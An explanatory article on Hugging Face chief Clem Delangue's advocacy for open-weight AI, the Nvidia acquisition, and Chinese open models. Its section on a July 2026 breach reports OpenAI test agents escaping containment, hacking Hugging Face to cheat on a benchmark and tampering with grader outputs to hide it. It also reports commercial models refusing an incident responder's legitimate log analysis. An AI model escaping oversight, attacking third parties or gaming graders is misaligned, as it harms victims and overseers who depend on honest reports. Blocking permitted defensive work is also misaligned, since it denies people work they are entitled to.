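# Clem Delangue's X account and its advocacy for open-source AI

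## Who is posting, what the account covers and how far it reaches

Clément Delangue, who goes by Clem, is a French entrepreneur and the chief executive of Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing AI models. He posts on X as @ClementDelangue. Many of his posts argue for open AI, meaning that developers should publish their models for other people to download, run and change. The best-known companies mostly sell access to their models instead. The account matters to debates about AI policy because Delangue sees more of how people use open models than almost anyone, and he makes his living from their use.

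Delangue started Hugging Face in New York in 2016 with two other Frenchmen, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf. They named it after an emoji, as Forlini recounts in *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji* (2026). The company centres on the Hub, a site where anyone can upload or download models, datasets and small applications. Nvidia, the chipmaker, agreed to buy the company in September 2026. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that the Hub had more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and that over 200,000 companies used it. These figures come from the buyer, and many of the 3 million models are adapted or compressed copies of a few famous ones, but the Hub is still by far the largest site for sharing models.

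### Open, open-weight and closed

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training sets. Whoever holds the file can run the model and alter it, so most of the argument about openness is about who gets the file.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in the same week as the Nvidia deal, is a closed model. OpenAI keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers use the model through an app or an API, a paid connection that lets their software send it requests. OpenAI can therefore watch for misuse, change the model overnight or cut a customer off. R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is an open-weight model. Anyone can download it and run it without DeepSeek knowing, but DeepSeek kept back the training data, so outsiders can't rebuild R1 from scratch or check what went into it. Both are possible with OLMo, because the Allen Institute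 for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes the training code and training text along with the weights. Strictly speaking, only a model released this way is open-source AI.

Delangue seldom uses "open source" in the strict sense and usually means anything with downloadable weights. When he announced the Nvidia deal on X on 3 September 2026, he wrote that open-source AI had proved to be "a complement, and even an alternative, to closed-source APIs". Most of the models that compete with those APIs are open-weight ones whose makers withhold the data. Huang, announcing the same deal, distinguished the two by writing of "open source and open weight models". In another post, Delangue cited Harvard research that put the value of open-source software to companies at $8.8 trillion. He added that he suspected the effect was even greater for AI and said someone should study it. But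 extrapolating from software to AI is a big leap, because a programmer can read open-source code line by line and see what it does, and nobody can yet read a file of weights that way. When he claims a benefit that comes from inspection, it helps to ask which kind of openness he means.

### What he posts about

Digg, a news site that follows what people in AI post on X, sorted 200 of his recent posts by topic. Open-source AI came first with 35.7%, and the Hub second with 22.6%. After those came agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), local AI, which means models running on the user's own machine, and robots. (Neither percentage is a whole number of posts out of 200, so Digg's base was probably a bit different, or it counted some posts more than once.)

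The causes and products in that list are hard to separate. The second topic is his own website. Local AI depends on weights that people can download, usually from that website. The robots are partly products too. On 27 August 2026 he unveiled Microduck, a $399 open-source robot from Hugging Face that can walk and roller-skate.

Delangue does more than promote his business. In September 2024, he complained that an AI system is "processing", not "thinking", and called it "cheap snake oil" to suggest otherwise, although his business grows with enthusiasm for AI. A month later, he wrote that X felt like the "propaganda machine" of its owner, Elon Musk. SuperX's *Get live statistics and analysis of clem's profile on X*, a page from an account-tracking service, lists 31,584 posts. He also uses LinkedIn and Bluesky, and readers know some of the posts attributed to his X account from the versions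 there.

### Followers, views and the press

In June 2026 the account had about 360,500 followers, including prominent AI researchers. By late October SuperX recorded 728,953, roughly double. Between the two counts, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and the Nvidia deal followed. That news presumably brought many of the new followers.

Views of single posts vary far more. A post of 9 June 2026 had 36,300 views and one of 4 July had 29,400, both within hours of going up. That is about a tenth of his June following or a little less. SuperX's list of his most-liked posts belongs to another world:

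- 4.57 million views for the Microduck announcement
- 1.69 million for his post of 21 July tracing the breach to OpenAI
- 1.51 million for the Nvidia announcement

The two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. SuperX counted days or weeks after posting, and a list of the most-liked posts leaves out the thousands that few people noticed. The June and July figures are probably closer to an ordinary day, and they would have kept rising. The three big posts also carried company news. His arguments usually reach fewer people, though a jibe on 11 September about whom people consult on AI extinction risk reached 862,000.

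X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, whether or not they read it, and one person can count several times. X also shows people posts from accounts they don't follow. Delangue once complained that it served him dozens of Musk's posts a day although he didn't follow Musk. The post got 1.51 million views, about twice Delangue's October following, and about 13,400 likes. The view count shows that X displayed the post widely, but not how many people took in the case for open models or agreed with it.

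View counts also miss what happens to a post outside X, as the Nvidia announcement shows. Delangue posted it about four minutes after Huang's announcement, and Musk reposted it just under two hours later. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia's $12.93 Billion Hugging Face Deal Moves It Deep Into AI Software* (2026) treated the repost itself as market news. The Stack, a technology news site, built its sub-heading from Delangue's phrases about needing "more compute, more support" and more visibility. Three months later, International Business Times' *Hugging Face CEO Says Super Excited to Join Nvidia, Defends Jensen Huang* (2026) presented his line about open-source AI being at an "inflection point" as something he had said after the deal, without mentioning X.

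Reporters pick up his opinions as well as his news. Wccftech based its article *The U.S. Will Be ‘Cooked’ in the AI Industry* on an earlier post warning that American AI would lose out to China if American companies stopped sharing their science. Because reporters watch his posts, his readers on X may well be the smaller part of his audience.

### What he stands to gain

Hugging Face offers most of the Hub's features for free and charges for extras such as private hosting for companies and computing time. Its market is people who build on downloadable models, and it would have little to sell if they all moved to closed APIs. In July 2026 Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, in *Hugging Face’s CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing* (2026), discussed the company passing $100 million in annual recurring revenue. By September the annualised figure was $150 million, according to Stanciuc in *Nvidia confirms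 it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (2026). Hugging Face had raised $395 million from investors by then, most recently in a 2023 round that valued it at $4.5 billion. Its backers included chip and cloud companies, which have their own reason to like open models, since running them requires chips and data centres.

The sale to Nvidia makes Delangue's posts matter much more. The full price is $12,930,300,000, about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue. According to International Business Times, which draws on a regulatory filing, about $11.9 billion goes to Hugging Face's stockholders and up to about $1 billion in Nvidia stock is for retaining employees who move to Nvidia. The deal is Nvidia's largest outright acquisition. Nvidia spent more, $20 billion, on the chip start-up Groq in December 2025, but that deal was for a technology licence and Groq's engineers. Nvidia expects to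 close the Hugging Face purchase in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve it.

Delangue and Huang both say that Delangue approached Huang. A year earlier, Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026). Delangue said he changed his mind because he wants 100 million people to "own their intelligence rather than rent it" and thought Hugging Face couldn't achieve that by itself.

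The acquisition raises an obvious worry that Hugging Face will lose its neutrality. Models on the Hub run on chips from Nvidia's rivals and on any company's cloud, and Stanciuc considers that neutrality a big reason developers use it. Nvidia has responded with four promises, according to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks whether executives keep their word. Three are in the company's filing with the US securities regulator: the platform will stay open, people can keep uploading and downloading the models and datasets they choose, and other chipmakers' products will stay supported. The fourth, that nobody will have to use Nvidia's computing to build on Hugging Face or deploy through it, appears in Huang's own posts but not in the filing. Delangue went further on X and wrote that Nvidia had committed to keeping the platform "independent", a word absent from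 Huang's announcement. The word is strange for a company about to become part of another, and it's unclear what would count as breaking that commitment.

None of these promises applies until the deal closes. Axios, in *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), said to watch whether Nvidia steers developers toward its own products. Nvidia could do that without breaking any of the four promises, for instance by making its own chips the easiest to choose. US Justice Department officials have been asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report that Stan summarised in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, adds that the questions are part of a wider inquiry, begun under the Biden administration, into Nvidia's acquisitions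 and sales tactics, and that such an inquiry does not prove wrongdoing.

Huang, who had made the promises, then resigned. Nvidia's board accepted his resignation on 11 November 2026 and announced it the next day, amid reports about his private life that included a relationship with a woman whom US intelligence agencies suspect of spying for China. Huang has denied sharing sensitive information. On X, Delangue called it a really sad day and promised to fight for open-source AI harder than ever. On 13 November Le Monde Informatique based an article on that post, as did Begeek in *Hugging Face au cœur des incertitudes autour de Nvidia* (2026), and both asked whether Nvidia's commitment to open models would continue without Huang. The question became less urgent when the board reinstated him on 23 November. Nvidia said the vote was unanimous and that a committee of independent directors would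 complete its investigation.

On 6 December, Margaret Brennan asked Delangue on CBS's *Face the Nation* whether he still trusted Nvidia with his company. "Yeah, we do," he answered, according to International Business Times. He said the scandal felt almost like "a smear campaign" and a "trial by headlines" without much basis in fact. The next day he told CNBC that Hugging Face was "super excited to join Nvidia".

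Those answers deserve very little weight. The board's investigation was still running, and nothing suggests that Delangue knew more about the facts than anyone else. As a co-founder, he presumably also holds a fair share of the stock that Nvidia will buy for $11.9 billion if the deal survives, and a person in that position would say he trusted the buyer whether or not he did.

The same reasoning applies to his case for open models, within limits. If Delangue would call open models safer whether or not they were, his saying so is poor evidence that they are, but it is no evidence that they aren't. People on the other side often have a stake too, since OpenAI earns its money from closed models, and discounting everyone with an interest would leave few people in the debate who have ever run a large AI service. His interest may also partly result from his beliefs, because someone who believes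 in open models is more likely to build a company on them. Still, because he has an interest, his case should rest on evidence rather than his word. Outsiders can check download counts and test scores, and a year after the sale closes they will be able to check whether a model built for AMD's chips still gets equal treatment on the Hub.

It also makes his occasional awkward admissions more useful. In the post announcing the sale, Delangue conceded that open-source AI could rival closed APIs on a larger scale only with more computing power and support. He was admitting a real limit of the approach he advocates, even if it was also his reason for selling.

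## The argument that open models are safer than closed ones

The main safety argument for keeping a model closed is that, after release, its developer can still change it or cut off people who misuse it. Nobody can do that once thousands of people have copied the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models but doesn't sell any, makes this argument in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It calls the risk from releasing a dangerous model's weights "persistent and irreversible", because people can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them where nobody can monitor the use.

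Someone who downloads a model's weights can remove two kinds of safeguard. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and anyone with the weights can train a model further until it stops refusing. Developers also run separate programs that screen requests and answers, but these protections work only while somebody chooses to run them, and a person running a downloaded model can leave them out. OpenAI relies heavily on such protections outside the model. In its August 2026 technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face, it described preliminary experiments in which it restored them. With the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product in place, the tendency to attack systems outside the assigned task could fall to under 1% of its earlier level. The exact figure deserves some caution, because OpenAI was testing its own product after an embarrassing failure.

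OpenAI also used its ability to recall a model. By 23 July it had shut down the family of research models behind most of the break-in and locked away their weights. It found and stopped one more version on 29 July. If OpenAI had published those weights, other people would still be running the models.

### Concentration and asymmetry

Delangue worries more about who controls access to AI models. On 9 June 2026 he argued that the concentration of power, capabilities and wealth was the biggest risk in AI. A company that can cut off a dangerous user can also cut off a competitor or a whole country, and a customer who has built a business on its API can't do much about it. Open weights are a remedy for this, because someone who has downloaded DeepSeek's R1 can keep running it whatever DeepSeek later decides.

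Open weights do much less to reduce the concentration of wealth and computing power. The largest models need expensive chips to run and far more of them to train, and publishing a model's weights doesn't give anyone more chips. (Delangue has since agreed to sell his company to the leading maker of these chips.) He also calls concentration the "biggest" risk, so he needs to show that it is worse than the alternatives. As more people hold a capable model, it becomes harder for one company to dominate, but more likely that someone will do something terrible with the model. How someone ranks those two risks probably depends on how dangerous they expect models to become. Concentration is surely the bigger worry with a model that drafts contracts, but that's much less obvious with one that can take over a company's network in a weekend.

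Delangue has made a safety case for openness since at least June 2023, when he told the US House science committee that open AI prevents "black box" systems and makes companies more accountable. By September 2026 he was putting more weight on security. On 23 September he briefed the UN Security Council alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that France convened the meeting and that it was the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio told the ambassadors that the leading companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and have no convincing technical solutions.

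According to Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026), Delangue argued that the main risk was asymmetry, with a handful of private companies holding the strongest models while everyone else has to defend themselves without them. He also wanted people to be able to audit the AI in vital infrastructure, and companies to publish the complete logs when their agents escape a test. Goodtech is a French site that covers open source and clearly sympathises with him. It also gives the length of an attack that lasted days as "a few hours", so its paraphrases may be a bit stronger than what he said.

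The asymmetry argument is a better argument for security than the concentration argument because it holds even if every lab means well. Attackers will eventually get strong models, by stealing them or waiting for cheaper ones, and defenders who have never had access to one will be unprepared. Delangue wants defenders to have models they can run and inspect on their own machines. "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret," he said in the statement that OpenAI (2026) published on 21 July, and he called for broad access to AI for defenders everywhere.

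### The July 2026 breach

OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could attack software. The test, called ExploitGym, consists of hacking exercises, and OpenAI had switched off many of the usual protections to see the most the models could do. Agents running on these models got out of the closed test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions, and broke in to get them so they could cheat on the test.

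Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports more than 17,000 recorded events. On 27 July the company refined this to about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, in a technical timeline summarized in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The figure of 17,000 that Delangue's supporters repeat is therefore sound, but it counts the agents' attempts, most of which failed. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's longer span presumably includes the preparations, since the company worked partly from the agents' own logs on another company's service.

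The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, a research institute OpenAI brought in for an independent review, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly. People had previously assumed that one or two had.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for the Hub, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and copied four private code repositories. The only customer content Hugging Face found they had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to the exercises the agents were trying to solve.

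Delangue's argument rests mostly on what happened during the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack logs with frontier models through commercial APIs. The logs were full of real attack commands, so the providers' guardrails, which Hugging Face said "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", blocked the requests. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and they refused "a large part" of the work, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

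Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The investigators used it to decipher most of the agents' encrypted material and did in hours what usually takes days. Running the model locally also kept all the attack data on Hugging Face's systems, which mattered because the logs referred to stolen credentials.

Delangue told CBS on 2 August, "We defended ourselves with an open model," and added that an API's guardrails would have made this impossible (quoted in Stan, 2026, *American models broke into Hugging Face*). That's mostly fair, but he conflates defence with investigation. Hugging Face described using GLM-5.2 to work out what the agents had done. An AI-assisted alarm system had detected the intrusion, and Hugging Face didn't name the model behind it. The investigation also doesn't support the "inspect" half of his remedy, because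 the staff needed to run GLM-5.2 without someone else's filter, but nothing they described depended on seeing how it worked inside.

Hugging Face drew a more modest lesson than its chief executive did. It advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an attack, and wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Security specialists with no stake in the Hub agree with this advice, which seems sound. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the commercial models' refusal the most "quietly important detail" of the affair and recommends that readers plan their investigation tools around it.

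### Engineering mistakes, or something in the models

Delangue blamed the breach on engineering mistakes, and much in OpenAI's own report supports him. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in the same kind of test, and on-call staff advised that stopping it wasn't necessary. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and patched what it had found. It resumed cyber testing on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day.

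OpenAI's next steps were slow too. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. This complicates the closed labs' argument that keeping the weights lets them monitor how their models are used, because Hugging Face noticed the attack first even though OpenAI had every opportunity to monitor its models.

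But "engineering mistakes" describes only part of the problem. OpenAI also called the behaviour "misaligned", meaning that the models pursued their task in ways their developer didn't intend. It found that cheating became more common as the research model was trained, because the training sometimes rewarded it. The models also sometimes tried to hide cheating from automated graders by tampering with their outputs. Impossible tasks made the behaviour worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board.

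Rewarding a model for cheating is arguably also an engineering mistake, but of a different kind, because tighter security in the test environment doesn't fix it. If a developer published the weights of a model trained this way, every downloaded copy would also tend to cheat.

In October Delangue complained that a Netflix documentary had treated the agents as if they were persons and had not mentioned the missing containment. He had a point about the omission, though OpenAI did have containment. It was weak and had already failed in June, and a viewer who doesn't know that will blame the software for a decision that people made. Talk of agents with wills of their own can make a company seem less responsible. Schneier, a security expert, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the US computer-crime law. Still, a model can learn to cheat without being a person. Delangue's explanation is also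 convenient for someone who wants models released, because if the fault lay entirely in OpenAI's test environment, the breach would be no reason to restrict the models.

He has called for companies to publish their escaped agents' logs, which would help to settle such arguments. Hugging Face published its detailed timeline on 27 July. OpenAI followed a day later with a short list of updates, but didn't publish its full report until 26 August. A rule requiring disclosure would have sped up that report, but it would work just as well for closed models, so the proposal is good but does little to support the case for open weights.

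### Who gains more from a downloadable model

Open models are safer overall only if releasing weights helps defenders more than it helps attackers. The breach shows that guardrails can hinder a defender, but it involved no attacker using an open model, so it can't establish that defenders benefit more.

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. In an earlier assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC had judged it almost certain that most cyber threat groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

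Attackers also have access to capable open models. Lawfare cites an independent safety evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January 2026. In that evaluation, Kimi 2.5 was competitive with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which were only one to two months older, on structured cybersecurity tasks, but it was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

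Delangue's side can answer that the NCSC also found the autumn attacks weren't novel, only faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Some of the attackers also used resold access to models behind an API. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that a state-sponsored group turned Anthropic's Claude Code, a closed coding tool, into an autonomous attack platform. So guardrails stopped Hugging Face from reading its own logs but failed to stop a government's hackers.

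That comparison counts only known incidents, which makes open models look somewhat safer than they are, though it's unclear by how much. Anthropic could document the misuse because the attackers were using its service. Mishcon de Reya points out that sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid such monitoring, in which case nobody would have a record to publish.

AISI's argument is harder for Delangue to answer because AISI starts from the same asymmetry but sees it as useful. On this view, if the strongest closed models are ahead of the open ones, the gap protects people by giving defenders with access to the closed models some time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can download something similar without the safeguards. But this works only if enough defenders have access during that time. If only a few dozen large companies do, a small hospital gets no head start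 and faces the same attackers when the gap closes.

Closed labs widen that circle through vetted access. A company checks who a defender is, then gives them a model with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI runs such a programme and added Hugging Face to it after the breach. A similar arrangement with Anthropic before the breach might well have prevented the refusals. That weakens the claim that defenders need open weights, since in July they mainly needed a model that would do the work.

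Vetted access still leaves two problems. One is scale, which is why Delangue keeps asking for access for every defender. Vetting takes time and staff, and the volunteers who maintain a widely used piece of software may not have applied before they need it. The other is that defenders still have to send their evidence to somebody else's computers. When Hugging Face was reading those logs, it didn't know whose model had attacked it. If it had used vetted access to OpenAI's models, it would have sent the evidence to the company whose agents had broken in.

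A model on the defender's own machines solves both problems, but it doesn't have to be the strongest one. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse an attack driven mainly by an unreleased OpenAI model. That's a strong argument for capable open-weight models, but it undercuts Delangue's claim that keeping the best ones closed leaves everyone else defenceless. A lab could give vetted defenders its newest model first and publish the weights after they had made repairs. However, a defender might need the best model available to prevent an attack, because finding a flaw before the attacker does is harder than reading the logs afterwards.

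## His case for Chinese open-weight models

GLM-5.2 came from a Chinese company, as do most of the models that Delangue cites as proof that openness works. He praised them on X as they were released, starting with DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and then Qwen, the model family of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. In spring 2026 he praised Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot AI in Beijing that the American company Cursor used as the base of its coding model Composer 2.

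R1 drew attention, and within a year it became the most-liked model on the Hub, where Meta's Llama family had dominated. Developers build more with Qwen, and by March 2026 they had published more than 113,000 adapted versions of it. Kimi K2.5 helps his argument most, because Cursor, an American company, chose it as the base for a product it sells. Other American companies do this too, and Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls large Chinese models crucial for many US start-ups that want to tune their own model.

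By August 2026, Delangue was telling CNBC that the Chinese were "clearly dominating on open models right now", Stan reports. He makes three claims that need separate evidence: that people use Chinese models most, that openness put them in front, and that comparing open models with closed services is unfair. The third gives him a reason to dismiss test scores that would undercut the other two.

### What the download counts measure

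In March, Hugging Face (2026) reported in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the Hub over a year, the largest share of any country. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the American share as 36.5% and the period as February 2025 to February 2026. The 41% figure was about six months old when reporters cited it alongside Delangue's August interview.

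Downloads are only a rough measure of how much a model is used. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that the Hub counts any request for a model's files, including requests from software. A server that fetches a model every time it restarts can add hundreds of downloads, while a bank that copies the model once and runs it for all its staff adds one. Automated tests also inflate the count, since they often load a small model just to check that code still works.

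Small models are Alibaba's strength. In February 2026, six of Alibaba's small Qwen models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax combined. About three quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and many models that size can run on a good laptop.

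The shares also depend on which models are counted in the total. Hugging Face attributes about half of all-time downloads to models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear home country. The 41% and 36.5% leave less than a quarter for everyone else, so the yearly figures presumably treat those models differently. The data-graphics site Voronoi cites a study by MIT and Hugging Face that put China's share at 17.1% and the US share at 15.8% for the year to August 2025. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the US among popular new models. China leads in every count, by between about one and sixteen percentage points.

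Lambert and Brand kept their own count of downloads for about 1,500 leading language models. They found 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026 and 723 million of American ones, with China passing the US in late July 2025. Their check is only partly independent, because it uses the Hub's data and Lambert campaigns for American open models, a cause that a Chinese lead helps. Their figures from OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many models and measures the text they process, are better evidence. Most of that text reflects real demand, whereas downloads can include automated tests fetching the same file repeatedly. Among the most-used open models on OpenRouter, the Chinese share rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months.

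Delangue is right that Chinese models lead in use, but one company's Qwen models had 942 million of those 1.15 billion downloads, or about 82%. American models compare much better at the largest sizes. When Lambert and Brand adjusted downloads for model size and time since release, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the baseline for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well short.

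Alibaba's more recent numbers need extra caution. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that total for the previous six months. Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February, which would come to about 920 million over six months at the same rate. Either downloads more than tripled or Alibaba counts many that Lambert and Brand leave out, such as downloads of image models and of copies on other sites.

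All of these figures are shares of open models, which are still the smaller part of the market. Delangue told Turing Post, an AI newsletter, that 99% of workloads were calls to big proprietary models, which was probably an exaggeration. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a Mozilla report that gives open models 20% of usage but only 4% of revenue.

### Sharing and silos

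Delangue attributes the Chinese lead to Chinese labs building on each other's published work while the big US labs are "building in silos". On 4 July 2026 he posted that sharing makes labs "an order of magnitude more efficient" (about ten times).

If DeepSeek publishes a training method that works, Moonshot doesn't have to use chips and months of work to rediscover it. Moonshot designed Kimi K2 much like DeepSeek's V3. Publishing also spread quickly among Chinese companies after R1. Baidu went from no releases on the Hub in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent each released eight or nine times as many as before.

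The tenfold figure is much harder to support. The closest thing to evidence is in Hugging Face's spring report, which says open models are reaching costs 10 to 1,000 times lower than those of the largest developers' flagship models. But that compares cheap models with expensive ones, and a small model would also be cheap to train at a lab that shared nothing. A proper test would compare labs that share their work with labs of similar size that don't.

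Sharing alone could make a lab ten times more efficient only if other people's work replaced nine tenths of its spending. That's believable for a small company that lightly adapts finished weights, but much less so for DeepSeek training a new model from scratch, because it still has to pay for the training run even if it uses published methods.

Chinese labs also look efficient for other reasons. DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million for V3 covered only the final training run, not the earlier research and failed experiments, so it shouldn't be compared with an American lab's whole budget. Engineers' pay is generally lower in China. US export controls have also limited Chinese labs' supply of advanced chips, which gives them a strong reason to economise whether or not they publish anything.

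Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. In July 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones, and called this theft. Delangue replied that "we know distillation to be a very small factor" and that everyone does it, including US companies, according to The Next Web's *Washington wants to sanction Chinese AI for ‘theft’*. His point that everyone does it is fair, but it doesn't show how much Chinese labs gained. Hugging Face hosts finished models and doesn't watch labs train them, so it's unclear how he would know the factor is small.

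Anthropic evidently thinks the effect of distillation is large enough to be worth losing money to prevent. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes the defences the company reported in October. It banned tens of thousands of accounts and said copiers could now extract 90 to 99% less reasoning text, though the defences lost it some revenue and took engineering work. These figures are Anthropic's own, and they measure attempts to copy rather than what the copiers' models learned. If other US labs adopt similar defences and Chinese progress continues at the same pace, Delangue will look right about distillation.

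A more basic problem for the silos argument is that American labs can read whatever Chinese labs publish. In Delangue's own favourite example, Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. A lab that keeps its own research secret can still use what other labs publish, so sharing better explains how Chinese labs narrowed the gap than how they would pull ahead.

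Delangue's side can reasonably answer that publishing helps labs avoid repeating each other's failures. OpenAI can read DeepSeek's papers but not Anthropic's unpublished work, so the two American labs may each spend a fortune on the same failed approach without ever finding out. Publishing can also attract better staff, as Delangue told Turing Post. I expect those gains are real but well short of tenfold.

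Weaker competition is enough to explain the download figures without any of this, since the best American models are closed and Chinese companies don't have to compete with them on the Hub. Releases have also become less complete. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Labs that publish their weights and methods but not their data are still partly in silos.

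### The engine and the car

Lambert doubts that open models will catch up with closed ones soon, or perhaps ever. When Turing Post put this to Delangue, he said the comparison was unfair, like saying "My engine is never going to be better than the car." An API may answer a question using several models, a router that chooses between them, and software that lets the model search or run code. Someone who downloads weights gets only the model.

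He has a point. OpenAI's experiments after the July breach suggested that the instructions and software around a model can change its behaviour enormously. Developers also built much of today's agent software for closed APIs, so an open model can score badly because the software doesn't suit it.

But the analogy doesn't show that open models are as good as closed ones. A tester can check by giving both the same tools, software and budget. Because DeepSeek and Moonshot also sell access through their own APIs, a buyer can compare complete services by how much of the buyer's real work each finishes per dollar. It is also fair to compare open models with each other. On Arena, where people choose between two answers without knowing which model wrote them, the best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024. Lambert and Brand found the Chinese lead in quality smaller than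 the lead in downloads, which makes sense if most people pick whichever free model is slightly better.

Delangue doesn't stick to the analogy. In the same interview he said the gap had been shrinking, and in August he suggested that Chinese models might soon dominate the frontier. He can't know either of those things if open weights and closed APIs can't be compared. His stronger argument is that many users don't need the best model. A local one costs almost nothing to run on hardware they already own, and it keeps their data private. For a task like sorting invoices, low cost and privacy may well matter more than a slightly higher test score.

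### Censorship, security and dependence

Chinese models often refuse questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, or repeat the Chinese government's position. Delangue raised this worry himself in late 2024, when he told a French podcast that a Chinese chatbot would answer a question about Tiananmen differently from a French or American one. In August 2026, he responded to such worries by saying that American companies can modify the weights and run them wherever they like. Perplexity, an American AI search company, had already shown that modification can work when it retrained R1 in early 2025 to answer questions it used to avoid. But Perplexity knew what to look for, and a slant that nobody thinks to test for would survive. Most people who download a model also probably never retrain it.

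On security, the reply best answers the fear that data will flow to China, since companies can run the model on their own computers. Hidden flaws are harder to address, because a developer could train a model to write unsafe code in certain circumstances, and nobody can yet read the weights well enough to rule that out. Nvidia's Jensen Huang says companies can isolate such models in secure test environments. But OpenAI mistakenly thought it had done that in July, and isolation doesn't help when a person copies the model's unsafe code into a product.

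In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Delangue said his team had used "the American version of a Chinese model", which he said Nvidia had improved. He called the freedom to modify and host models one of the things that make them safe, wherever they come from. 快科技's *倒计时开始！Hugging Face CEO发声：中国AI今年年底超过美国* (2026) identifies the model as Nvidia's optimised version of GLM-5.2. Optimising a model usually means compressing it to run faster on particular chips, which leaves most of what it learned in place. If Z.ai had trained a flaw into GLM-5.2, Nvidia's version would probably have it too, although the phrase "American version" suggests that Nvidia had checked the model.

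Altering the weights does little to address a separate worry, dependence on a rival state. Downloaded copies would keep working, but Alibaba could stop publishing new models. Hugging Face found in its spring report that interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, so users depend more on new releases than on any one model.

Delangue has also said that a US ban would weaken defenders. In 国际在线's *抱抱脸CEO：在使用中国AI模型问题上 美国不要“自废武功* (2026), a report from China's state broadcaster, he rejects a ban outright because sensitive data has to stay on a company's own machines. The exchange is missing from the CBS transcript, and the report comes from a source that favors the message, so the wording may be slightly off, though the argument matches what he said on air. The argument doesn't show that defenders need a Chinese model, and it weakens as American models improve.

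### Washington's plans and the industry letter

The Trump administration revived the idea of a ban in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models and was free to download. According to Fortune (2026), the aims were to prevent a crippling cyber incident and keep the American lead. Bessent separately threatened sanctions against companies that had copied US models.

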